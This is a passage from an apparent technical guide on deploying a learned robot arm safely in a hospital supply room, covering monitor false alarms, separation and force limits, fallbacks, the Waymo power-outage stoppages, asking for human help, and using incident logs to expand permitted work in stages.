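If 10% of picks would fail, about two in three alarms are correct, but if only 1% would fail, about one in seven is. The monitor is equally good in both cases, but good picks are so common in the second that the 5% of them that trigger false alarms far outnumber the failures. With the same monitor, a smaller share of alarms will therefore be correct as the robot improves.

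This problem doesn't show up in published tests because the robots in them fail so often. Gu and colleagues collected equal numbers of failures and successes on the real arm. At that ratio, 95% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct.

The time staff spend checking false alarms also rises quickly with the false-alarm rate. At FIPER's detection rate of 91% and false-alarm rate of 35%, the supply room would have about 39 correct alarms and 160 false ones a day, or one alarm every seven minutes. If a nurse needs a minute to check each false alarm, the checks take 160 minutes, about twice the 78 minutes of staff time that the robot saves. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they take only 23 minutes. FIPER's 35% comes from other tasks and partly from deliberately altered conditions, so the rate in the supply room could be quite different. The hospital should measure it before paying for a monitor.

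Whether an alarm is worth answering depends on what it prevents. If 15% of alarms are right and each check takes a minute, staff spend about 6.7 minutes checking for every real failure they find. That isn't worthwhile if the failure would have taken four minutes to tidy up, but it is well worthwhile if the failure would have sent the wrong drug to a ward.

### What this does to staff attention

The five studies evaluate software, so how the alarms would affect nurses is a matter of judgement. At a failure rate of 1%, the supply room would have about 29 alarms a day, or one every 49 minutes, and 25 of them would be false. A nurse who has answered six false alarms is likely to respond more slowly to the seventh. If staff answer only half the alarms, they catch 45% of failures instead of 90%, even though the monitor's detection rate has not changed.

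Staff can also rely on a monitor too much. When most alarms are right, a nurse may take silence as proof that the tray is correct. The example monitor in the supply room would still miss about four failures a day, so the checks on each tray have to continue.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. If 1% of picks fail, the monitor could flag at most one good pick in 110 for half its alarms to be right, even if it still caught 90% of failures. Conformal prediction would need at least 109 successful runs to set a threshold that strict.

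Having the robot run a second check before it calls a nurse may be a better solution. Suppose it responds to each alarm by weighing the tray and scanning the barcode, and this rules out 80% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. At a failure rate of 1%, nurses would then receive about nine calls a day instead of 29, and 45% of those calls would be for real failures. If the robot also sent a picture of the shelf with each call, a nurse could dismiss many of the remaining false alarms without leaving the ward.

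## Stopping, falling back and asking for help

The hospital's runtime monitor will miss some failures, and a nurse may put a hand in the arm's path during a pick that looks normal. A separate controller can still prevent an injury by limiting the arm's speed and force and keeping it a safe distance from people, whatever movements the policy outputs. The robot also needs a fallback, an action to take when it cannot safely continue. The usual fallback is to stop, but stopping is dangerous for some robots.

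### Keeping enough distance to stop

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot far enough from people that it can stop before it touches them. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an early version from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Laser scanners measured where people were and how fast they moved, and the safety system calculated the necessary distance and stopped or restarted the robot. None of this depends on what the arm is holding, so it works equally well with familiar and unfamiliar objects.

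The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, which is now largely part of ISO 10218. It adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot is still:

*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

*S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, *S*<sub>r</sub> how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for a hand reaching past the point where the sensor detects it. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

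*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example with assumed values. A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 m/s every second, so it stops after half a second of braking. In the last column, the robot takes 0.06 seconds longer to react, slows by only 1.2 m/s every second, and has less accurate sensors.

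| Part of the distance | Normal conditions | Worse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.12 m | 1.75 m |
| The robot moves before braking | 0.20 m | 0.26 m |
| The robot moves while braking | 0.25 m | 0.42 m |
| Allowance for reach and measurement errors | 0.33 m | 0.43 m |
| Total | 1.90 m | 2.86 m |

Weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the 0.96 m increase, mostly because the person keeps walking while the robot slows down. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a wet floor could all weaken braking this way. If the controller still used 1.90 m under the worse conditions, a nurse 2 m away would seem to have 10 cm to spare but would be 86 cm too close. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require worst-case times in the calculation, so a supplier's average stopping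 time is not enough.

The controller can also turn the formula round and calculate the highest speed allowed at the current distance *S*. With *a* for the braking rate, *T*<sub>r</sub> for the reaction time, and *C* now standing for all the allowances together, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) applies the rule in this way, which gives

*v*<sub>max</sub> = √(*v*<sub>h</sub>² + (*aT*<sub>r</sub>)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT*<sub>r</sub> − *v*<sub>h</sub>

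| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 1.90 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 1.10 m | 0.41 m/s |
| 0.65 m or less | 0 |

Many robot cells use a simpler method. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with two fields. The robot runs at normal speed while the outer field is empty, slows linearly as someone crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner one. With the distances in the table, the robot's speed during this slowdown is always slightly lower than the formula allows, so the simpler method loses a little time without making the robot less safe.

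A nurse fetching something from the same shelf would stand within 0.65 m of the arm, so the robot would have to stand still. If nurses spent two minutes at the shelves 60 times a day, it would stand still for two hours. The distance is much shorter under gentler assumptions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a small cobot that moves at 0.3 m/s and stops in 0.15 seconds, and a person who approaches at 0.8 m/s. Those values give about 0.35 m, if the cobot brakes steadily. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, which is more realistic for a hurried nurse, the distance is about 0.53 m.

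Engineers can also fit the protected space more closely around the arm. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the protected space around a factory robot consisted of spheres around each of its links, and the spheres grew as the robot sped up. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops. The German research organisation Fraunhofer projects a visible line on the floor and equipment around the robot, and cameras detect when a hand or even a finger interrupts the line. Fraunhofer developed this system because there was no way, in 2025, to show that AI-generated movements were themselves safe under the standards.

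### Limiting the force of a contact

The other main method accepts that the arm may touch someone and limits how hard. If *F*<sub>max</sub> is the highest permitted force on a part of the body and *k* is that part's stiffness, the highest speed is

*v*<sub>max</sub> = *F*<sub>max</sub> / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>r</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>h</sub>

Here *m*<sub>r</sub> and *m*<sub>h</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and of the body part. Assume a force limit of 140 newtons for a hand, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a hand of 0.6 kg and an arm of 10 kg. The arm may then move at about 0.68 m/s if the hand is free to move back. If the hand is against a shelf, it must absorb all of the arm's energy, which lowers the speed limit to about 0.16 m/s. A hand can be trapped in many places in a supply room, so the lower limit applies near the shelves. At that speed, reaching 60 cm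 would take nearly four seconds instead of about one.

The hospital could combine the two methods, letting the arm move faster when the room is empty and limiting its force when a nurse comes close.

### Harm that these limits do not prevent

Under separation monitoring, as Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains, a moving robot counts as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. Force limits similarly treat a gentle contact as harmless. Both assumptions can fail because of what the robot is carrying:

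| Hazard | Why the limits do not help |
|---|---|
| Sharp tool | The same force on a tip of 1 mm² produces 100 times the pressure it would on 1 cm² |
| Hot load | It can burn someone who touches it after the robot has stopped |
| Dropped object | A 1 kg bag that falls 1.5 m lands with the same energy however slowly the arm was moving |
| Wrong medicine | The harm happens on the ward, long after a slow and gentle delivery |

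The first part of ISO 10218 does not cover hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, so an integrator has to assess them separately. Most remedies are ordinary engineering. A cover can enclose a blade, a gripper can keep its hold when the power fails, the hospital can store heavy bags on low shelves, and the barcode check can catch a wrong medicine.

### Overriding a learned policy

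A scanner that stops the arm is a crude override. A finer one lets the policy propose each movement and changes it only as much as safety requires. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. At every step the controller looks for the movement *u* that is closest to the policy's proposal *u*<sub>*π*</sub>:

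minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>*π*</sub>‖² so that d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The condition makes *h* shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose *h* is the spare distance to a nurse and *γ* is 2 per second. When *h* is half a metre, that distance may shrink at up to 1 m/s. At 10 cm the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at zero the distance may not shrink at all. The override doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody can verify.

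*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) bases its barrier function *h* on how close the person and robot would come if the robot began to stop now. To predict this distance, the controller must have the person's distance, speed and acceleration, and the robot's own speed, reaction time and braking rate.

The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, so the safety margin has to cover any change. If a nurse lunges for a falling pack and accelerates by an extra 2 m/s² for half a second, she ends up 25 cm closer than predicted. That would use up most of the 33 cm that the worked case allows for all errors combined.

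A more serious problem is a person the sensors do not detect, such as a nurse crouching behind a trolley, because the calculation then leaves that person out. If a neural network finds the people in the camera images, it can make the same kinds of mistake in an unfamiliar room as the policy does, so the override depends on the robot interpreting the room correctly. A laser scanner that treats any unexpected object as a person avoids this dependence, but it also stops the robot for every stray box.

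An override also prevents only the harm that *h* describes. A controller that only measures distance to people won't stop the robot from pouring saline onto a power socket. The override may also block the policy's action without providing an alternative, leaving the robot standing in front of a nurse indefinitely while each waits for the other to move. Someone has to decide what the robot should do in that situation.

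### When stopping is dangerous

A fixed arm can stop in several ways. The controller can cut the power at once, brake first and then cut the power, or keep the motors powered and check that nothing moves. The best choice depends on the machine and what it is doing.

| Robot | What an immediate stop can do | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that has trapped a hand | Keep the hand trapped | Back off, or let someone push the arm away |
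| Mobile arm in a narrow aisle | Block the way out during a fire | Put the item down and drive to a marked bay |
| Patient lift | Leave the patient hanging | Lower the patient with reserve power or by hand |
| Walking robot | Make it fall on someone | Sit or kneel before the power goes off |
| Driverless car | Block traffic or an ambulance | Pull over out of the lane |

A patient lift needs brakes that hold if the power fails, since a fall would be worse than a delay. But a frightened or breathless patient can't stay in the air until a technician arrives, so nurses need a manual way to lower the patient. ISO 10218 doesn't apply here because it excludes robots that lift people.

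Even predicting a walking robot's stopping distance is difficult. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) places a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone who crosses it, beside a humanoid. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, every extra half-second adds 80 cm to the distance needed between the curtain and the robot. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. The study could therefore give only a distance based on the longest stopping time measured, and did not present it as certified.

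ISO 25785-1 is a planned safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. BSI, the British standards body, says it is meant to fill a gap, because the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 omits the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. In June 2026 the standard, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft under consultation, several stages short of publication. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028.

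Anyone who buys a walking robot before the standard exists cannot ask for a certificate under it. Even when finished, the first part will apply only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it will not cover homes and is unlikely to cover hospital wards.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at the same time that replies came late, and cars waited in the road.

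The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data Waymo submitted to the state regulator. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts probably misread this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800, so many cars must have stopped more than once.

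The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars on site. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stoppages to the loss of the mobile network, whereas Waymo blames the backlog of requests. More remote staff would help with a backlog but would not help a car that could not reach them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended its service sooner. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel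 Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) supports him on the timing. The mayor was already texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., but the company did not pause the service until six.

Asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal was a sensible precaution for a single car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars followed the same rule on the same evening. Tests on single cars would not have revealed this, and a company with one robot in each of fifty hospitals could make the same mistake. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they need to ask less often.

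California also tightened its rules for driverless cars. KQED reports that from July 2026 emergency crews must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Officials can order the cars out of an area, and The Robot Report says a company must pass the order on to its fleet within two minutes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes from Waymo's crash reports and found that other drivers had caused most of them. When Waymo's cars were at fault, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. One stopped in a freeway lane because it was not qualified to drive there, and a driver swerving round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet off the road. But moving after a stop can be worse. In 2023 a Cruise car stopped after a collision and then pulled over, dragging a woman underneath it for about 20 feet. No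 fixed rule about when to stop or move would have been right in every case, because the safe action depends on what is around and under the car.

### When a robot should ask

A person can supply some of the understanding a robot lacks. In Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), the roboticist Satyandra Gupta calls such a person a "human-on-call". The robot estimates whether it can pick a part from a bin before it tries, and contacts a remote operator if it is unsure. One operator can then help several robots, instead of watching one all day. Gupta argues that helping a robot before it makes a mistake usually costs far less than clearing up afterwards.

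Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the likely cost of a mistake. If the robot would be wrong with probability *p*, a mistake costs *L*, and a question costs *c*, it should ask when

*pL* > *c*

Suppose answering a robot's question takes a nurse one minute. If a failed pick takes four minutes to clear up, the robot should ask when its chance of failure is above 25%. If a wrong drug counts as 1,000 lost minutes, it should ask when the chance is above 0.1%. With one threshold for the whole supply room, the robot would ask either too often about gloves or too rarely about medicines.

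The calculation needs a trustworthy probability, which language models do not reliably provide. Ren, Dixit and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with a method called KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. One of their examples is a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo applies conformal prediction, the method that sets a monitor's alarm threshold, to a robot's choice of what to do next:

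1. A language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, with an extra option for "none of these".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, people have marked the right answers to a set of similar questions, and the engineers have used them to calculate a minimum probability.
4. The robot discards every option below that minimum. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

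In the supply room, a nurse might type "the small dressing". The model gives 45% to small gauze, 35% to a small adhesive dressing, 12% to large gauze and 8% to none of these. If the minimum is 20%, two options are left, and the robot asks which she wants. If she had typed "small gauze", one option might have received 90%, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

If the engineers choose an error rate of 10%, the right option will be among the options left in at least 90% of requests made under the same conditions as the marked examples. That guarantee is much too weak for requests involving medicines. An error rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 marked examples, and the robot would probably ask for help very often. Like a monitor's guarantee, this one no longer holds when the requests change, so examples from warehouse orders would not support a guarantee for nurses' notes.

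Later work has tried to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the language model a store of earlier cases, each with an explanation of what the person wanted and why the chosen plan was safe. The model retrieves similar cases before it rates its options. *Explore until Confident* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a robot that answers questions about a building, and lets it keep looking round until it is confident enough to answer. A robot that is unsure whether a box holds gauze can often find out by turning the box over, so the nurse doesn't have to come.

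These methods deal with uncertainty about what to do. They do not help when a robot has correctly chosen the saline but is about to drop it, so the robot still needs a monitor for its movements. KnowNo also relies on the person's answer, and a tired nurse may tap the first option without reading it.

When a robot asks for help, the job of responding may fall to someone who never agreed to do it. If a passenger falls asleep in a Waymo taxi and does not respond to a remote assistant, the company's procedures often require a call to the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 such calls in nine months, and only about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Waymo's calls are reasonable, because an assistant cannot always tell whether a passenger is breathing, but they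 leave ambulance crews to do the checking. Before the hospital installs its robot, it should agree who will respond to the robot's requests for help at night.

### Operating a robot from a distance

A remote operator can steer the robot directly or give it advice and let it carry out the movement. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes how Waymo's staff give advice by answering questions from the car. Direct steering suits places so unfamiliar that nobody could write useful rules for them in advance.

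After the tsunami of March 2011, radiation kept people out of much of the reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and nobody knew what state the stairs and corridors were in. *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants using Mobile Rescue Robots* (Nagatani et al., 2013) describes Quince, a tracked robot that operators sent in to take pictures and measure radiation. They steered it through a cable. In October 2011 the cable failed inside the Unit 2 building, and they had to leave Quince there.

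Losing a robot was acceptable because the alternative was to expose a person to the radiation. Quince could also go into an unseen situation without a policy trained for it, because people interpreted the pictures and chose every route. Its missions are good evidence of what a remotely steered machine can do, but they provide little evidence about whether a robot could have managed alone.

Home robots, by contrast, use remote help because their policies cannot yet do all the chores that buyers want. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, with deliveries planned for 2026. Owners could book a 1X employee to guide NEO remotely through chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Such a demonstration shows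 a buyer what the hardware can do under human control, so it is important to ask how much of it the policy did.

Remote help at home lets a stranger look around the house through the robot's cameras. 1X said owners would approve the sessions, could mark rooms as off limits, and could have people blurred in the images. These measures reduce what the operator sees, but the owner has to trust the company to apply them. In the hospital, the pictures might show a patient's name on a label or a face in the doorway. A still picture of one shelf is enough to answer most questions about stock, so the robot could send that instead of continuous video.

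Delay limits what an operator can prevent. If sending the pictures and commands takes 0.3 seconds in total and the operator needs 0.7 seconds to react, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre before it responds. That is too late to protect a nurse's hand, so the robot itself has to enforce the speed and distance limits. Advice is less sensitive to delay. "Take the box on the left" is just as useful a second later if nobody has moved the boxes.

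Workload is harder to plan for, because average demand can be manageable even when the busiest hour is not. Suppose one operator looks after 20 hospital robots, each of which calls nine times a day for four minutes at a time. The calls take up half of the operator's time, which seems manageable. But if a software fault makes all 20 robots call at once, the last one waits 76 minutes. Waymo told San Francisco officials that about 70 remote staff supported its fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That was enough on ordinary days, but the company would not tell the hearing when it would have more capacity for emergencies.

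A robot also has to cope when no answer comes. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required a connection. A supply-room robot should be able to put down what it is holding, fold its arm and clear the doorway without a network. It should also alert the ward that it has stopped, perhaps with a light and a buzzer, since a message would not get through. The hospital can test all this before putting the robot into service by switching off the network in the middle of a pick.

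## Using operating data to widen the range of permitted work

Every alarm, stop and call for help in the supply room can leave a record, and these records are the best evidence a hospital has for letting its robot do more. A supplier can add them to the fleet data it collects from other customers' robots. Lloyd's expected robots to stay out of unfamiliar work until both learning and data analytics had improved. Much of this analysis consists of logging events, sorting them by type and looking for causes. For each type, staff then decide whether to train the robot to handle it, change the room or equipment so that it no longer matters, or keep the robot away from it.

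### Logging and sorting events

A log that contains only failures is hard to use, because nobody can calculate a rate from it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, had this problem with driverless cars. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), its researchers could find mileage only for Waymo, so they could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. The hospital should therefore count every pick and keep a fuller record of four kinds of event:

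- interventions, when someone corrected, restarted or took over from the robot
- alarms from the runtime monitor, including false ones
- near misses, such as a safety stop with a nurse's hand just short of the arm
- odd events that did no harm, such as a box that arrived upside down.

The fuller record should include the software version, the instruction, the planned movements, and camera images from before and after the event. The earlier images often matter most, because a pack that falls at the tray may have slipped in the gripper ten seconds before.

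Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, advises buyers to ask a vendor how often its robot stops, what it does then, and who notices. If nobody notices a wrong bag of saline, the error never enters the log. Staff can look for such errors by checking random trays. If they check 20 a day for 20 days and find one wrong item in the 400 trays, the 10,000 trays filled in that time probably contained around 25 wrong items, though an estimate based on a single error is very uncertain.

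A useful event type groups events that the same remedy would prevent. "Dropped item" is too broad if some packs fall because the gripper pads are worn and others because the policy makes the robot grip them at the edge. Two people can test the sorting rules by separately classifying the same hundred events, then rewrite any rule they applied differently.

Sorting events by hand works for one hospital but not for a large fleet. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study of driverless cars, calls its own method of classifying written crash reports "unsustainable" as deployments grow. A supplier could have an AI model sort the events and ask people to check a sample.

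The cause of an event is often less obvious than its type. If most drops happen at night, the cause may be the lighting, or the night shift may order more pouches. Staff can find out by recreating the event and changing one condition at a time. The table uses assumed figures to show what the hospital might decide after 10,000 picks.

| Type of event | Times | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
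| A soft pouch slips | 800 | The policy grips it near the edge | Train with more pouches |
| A nurse reaches across the arm | 70 | The dressings are behind the tray | Move the dressings |
| The robot picks the wrong size of syringe | 3 | The labels are almost identical | Scan barcodes and separate the sizes |
| A glass ampoule breaks | 2 | The gripper squeezes too hard | Leave ampoules to nurses |
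| A balloon covers the camera | 1 | Someone tied a patient's gift to a trolley | Watch for similar events |

Training is a good remedy for the pouches because they provide plenty of examples and any remaining failure does little harm. The syringes are much rarer, but a wrong one could injure a patient, so the hospital needs a remedy that works whatever the robot's policy does. Forbidding the robot to handle ampoules adds little work if nurses would have to fetch only a few a day, and the hospital can lift the ban once the supplier has a gentler gripper.

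### Estimating how often something new will happen

The log can also show how much the robot has yet to encounter. Suppose the warehouse has logged 10,000 picks and sorted them into types, with ordinary successful picks as one type, and 40 types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next pick will be of a type never seen before:

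*M*<sub>0</sub> ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub> / *n* = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

Here *n* is the number of picks and *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen once. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) defines *M*<sub>0</sub> as the total probability of all types missing from the sample. At 500 picks a day, 0.4% means about two new types a day.

This works because, if the picks had arrived in random order, each would have been equally likely to come last. Of the 10,000 picks in the log, 40 are of a type that appears only once, so the chance that the last pick was of a type not seen before would have been 40 in 10,000.

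The estimate has a margin of error. If *f*<sub>2</sub> types occurred twice, a common approximation for the 95% margin is 1.96√(*f*<sub>1</sub> + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*. With 15 such types, the chance of something new lies between about 0.24% and 0.56%, or roughly one to three new types a day. A stricter limit appears in work by Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It allows for the worst possible mix of types, and with 95% confidence it puts the chance no higher than

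*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* + (1 + √2)√(ln 80 / *n*) ≈ 5.5%

That would be 27 new types a day, so 10,000 picks are far from enough to rule out frequent surprises without further assumptions.

A company that recalculates the estimate every evening and expands the work as soon as it looks low enough has given itself many chances to be lucky. Li and colleagues designed a method that stays valid however often someone looks. In a simplified version, the company bets against the claim that the chance of a new type is still at least 1%:

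1. It starts with a stake of 1.
2. After each pick of a known type, it multiplies the stake by 1.005.
3. After each new type, it multiplies the stake by 0.505.
4. When the stake reaches 20, it concludes that the chance has fallen below 1%.

If the chance were still 1% or more, the stake would not grow on average, so it would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With no new types, the company needs 601 picks, and each new type adds about 137. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points. Li and colleagues tried it on records of AI coding assistants, where it gave tighter limits than Good-Turing methods, but they did not test it on robots.

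### When the estimate fails

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next pick comes from the same conditions as those in the log, and that picks are independent. Moving the robot to the hospital violates the first assumption. The warehouse's 0.4% gives no information about catheters or hurried nurses, so the count has to restart in the supply room, and again after a major change in stock or software.

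Picks can also depend on each other. One misprinted batch of cartons may cause 30 identical events in an afternoon. These events then count as a familiar type, even though the robot has encountered only one unusual batch.

Consistent sorting matters just as much. If staff split the warehouse's events more finely and find 120 one-off types instead of 40, the estimate rises from two new types a day to six, although the robot has not changed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with recordings from motion sensors worn by people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78, and more of the recordings then fell into categories with few examples.

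Pal and colleagues also count the types of case that appear too rarely in a log to learn from. They sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, and about 95% had a diagnosis with fewer than five examples in the sample. This mostly shows that dividing so few admissions into narrow categories leaves few examples in each. But a hospital could similarly use its robot's log to calculate what share of picks involve products that the robot has handled fewer than, say, 50 times.

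### Many rare causes

Fixing the most common failures brings quick progress at first, but many kinds of failure may remain that are each very rare but together happen often. Koopman (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers will see each about ten times and can try to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they will see only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

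The same arithmetic applies to a robot that fails on 1% of its picks.

| | 10 causes, each 1 in 1,000 picks | 10,000 causes, each 1 in a million picks |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that 10,000 picks reveal | All 10 | About 100 |
| Failure rate after fixing them | Almost 0 | 0.99% |
| Causes seen exactly once | Almost none | About 99 |
| Good-Turing estimate | Almost 0 | About 1% |

The two robots start with the same failure rate, so the hospital cannot tell them apart by task success rate. Counting the failure types that have occurred only once lets it distinguish them and see early that fixing failures one at a time will not work.

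*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concluded that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car safe enough. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now considers this problem unlikely to be solved in the foreseeable future. Many rare cases are combinations of ordinary things. At a stop sign on a fixed pole, a car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. Koopman adds that retraining on a known case sometimes fails to correct it.

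One reply is to look for rare failures on purpose. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* proposes spending more of the testing budget on rare cases and then working out how often those cases occur in normal operation. Suppose half-empty saline bags make up one pick in 1,000. Random testing would need about 500,000 picks to include 500 of them, but testers can put 500 on the shelf. If the robot drops 100 of the 500, or 20%, these bags cause a failure in 0.001 × 20% of all picks, or one in 5,000.

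Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, uses software to search for such cases. According to EVMagz, the company says the search found a problem with detecting stalled vehicles that would have taken tens of thousands of miles to discover on the road. That is useful, but a surprise in Koopman's second example is about a million times rarer, occurring once in 100 billion miles. A search also leaves out hazards nobody thought of, as an assessor's list does.

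Koopman's example also assumes that every cause needs its own fix. But force limits and barcode checks work regardless of what caused the policy's mistake. The argument is therefore weaker for harms that a general safeguard can prevent, and strongest where safety depends on understanding the situation, as with the stop sign.

Koopman proposes having people help remotely with unfamiliar situations. For this to work, the robot must detect that it needs help, and the helper must understand the situation, have the time and controls to resolve it, and avoid mistakes. A robot whose policy is confidently wrong does not detect that it needs help, so remote staff cannot make up for a weak runtime monitor.

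### Expanding the work in stages

Since a clean log supports only the kind of work it covers, a hospital should extend that work in small steps. One possible plan for the supply room is:

| Stage | What the robot may do | Go further when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick dummy packs in an empty room | It meets the targets in the test plan | |
| 2 | Pick cartons by day with a supervisor beside it | It completes 3,000 picks with no harmful contact or wrong delivery | Either happens |
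| 3 | Pick cartons by day with a nurse on call | It averages five interventions a day or fewer for four weeks | It needs 12 in one day, or causes harm |
| 4 | Pick cartons at night too | Night staff answer its calls in time for four weeks | Calls go unanswered, or it causes harm |
| 5 | Pick soft pouches, at first by day with a supervisor | It meets the same targets for pouches alone | It fails those targets |

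Each stage changes as little as possible, so staff can tell what caused any new problem. The hospital should write the criteria beforehand, as with the test plan. It should also name someone who can pull the robot back without asking the supplier.

The limit of 12 interventions a day allows for chance variation. If a robot needs five a day on average and they occur independently, it will need ten or more on about one day in 31, but 12 or more on only about one day in 180. A limit of 12 would therefore send a sound robot back about twice a year.

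After a repair, the hospital has to check that the problem has gone. If the failure used to occur once in 1,000 picks, staff need about 3,000 picks without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the repair worked, which takes six days. If it occurred once in 100,000 picks, the same check would take 600 days, so staff have to recreate the situation in which the robot failed instead of waiting for it to come up again.

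Software updates need similar checks, because an update can bring back old failures or introduce new ones. The supplier can run the new policy on images from every type of event in the log and compare its movements with the old policy's. This shows only how the new policy would respond to each recorded image, since a different movement would change the next image. The hospital should therefore repeat the most serious cases with the real robot. Frequent updates also leave less data on each version. If the supplier updates the policy every month, each version makes about 15,000 picks, and a month without failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 5,000.

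A company with many robots should install an update on one of them first. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers react differently from one another.

### What driverless taxis show

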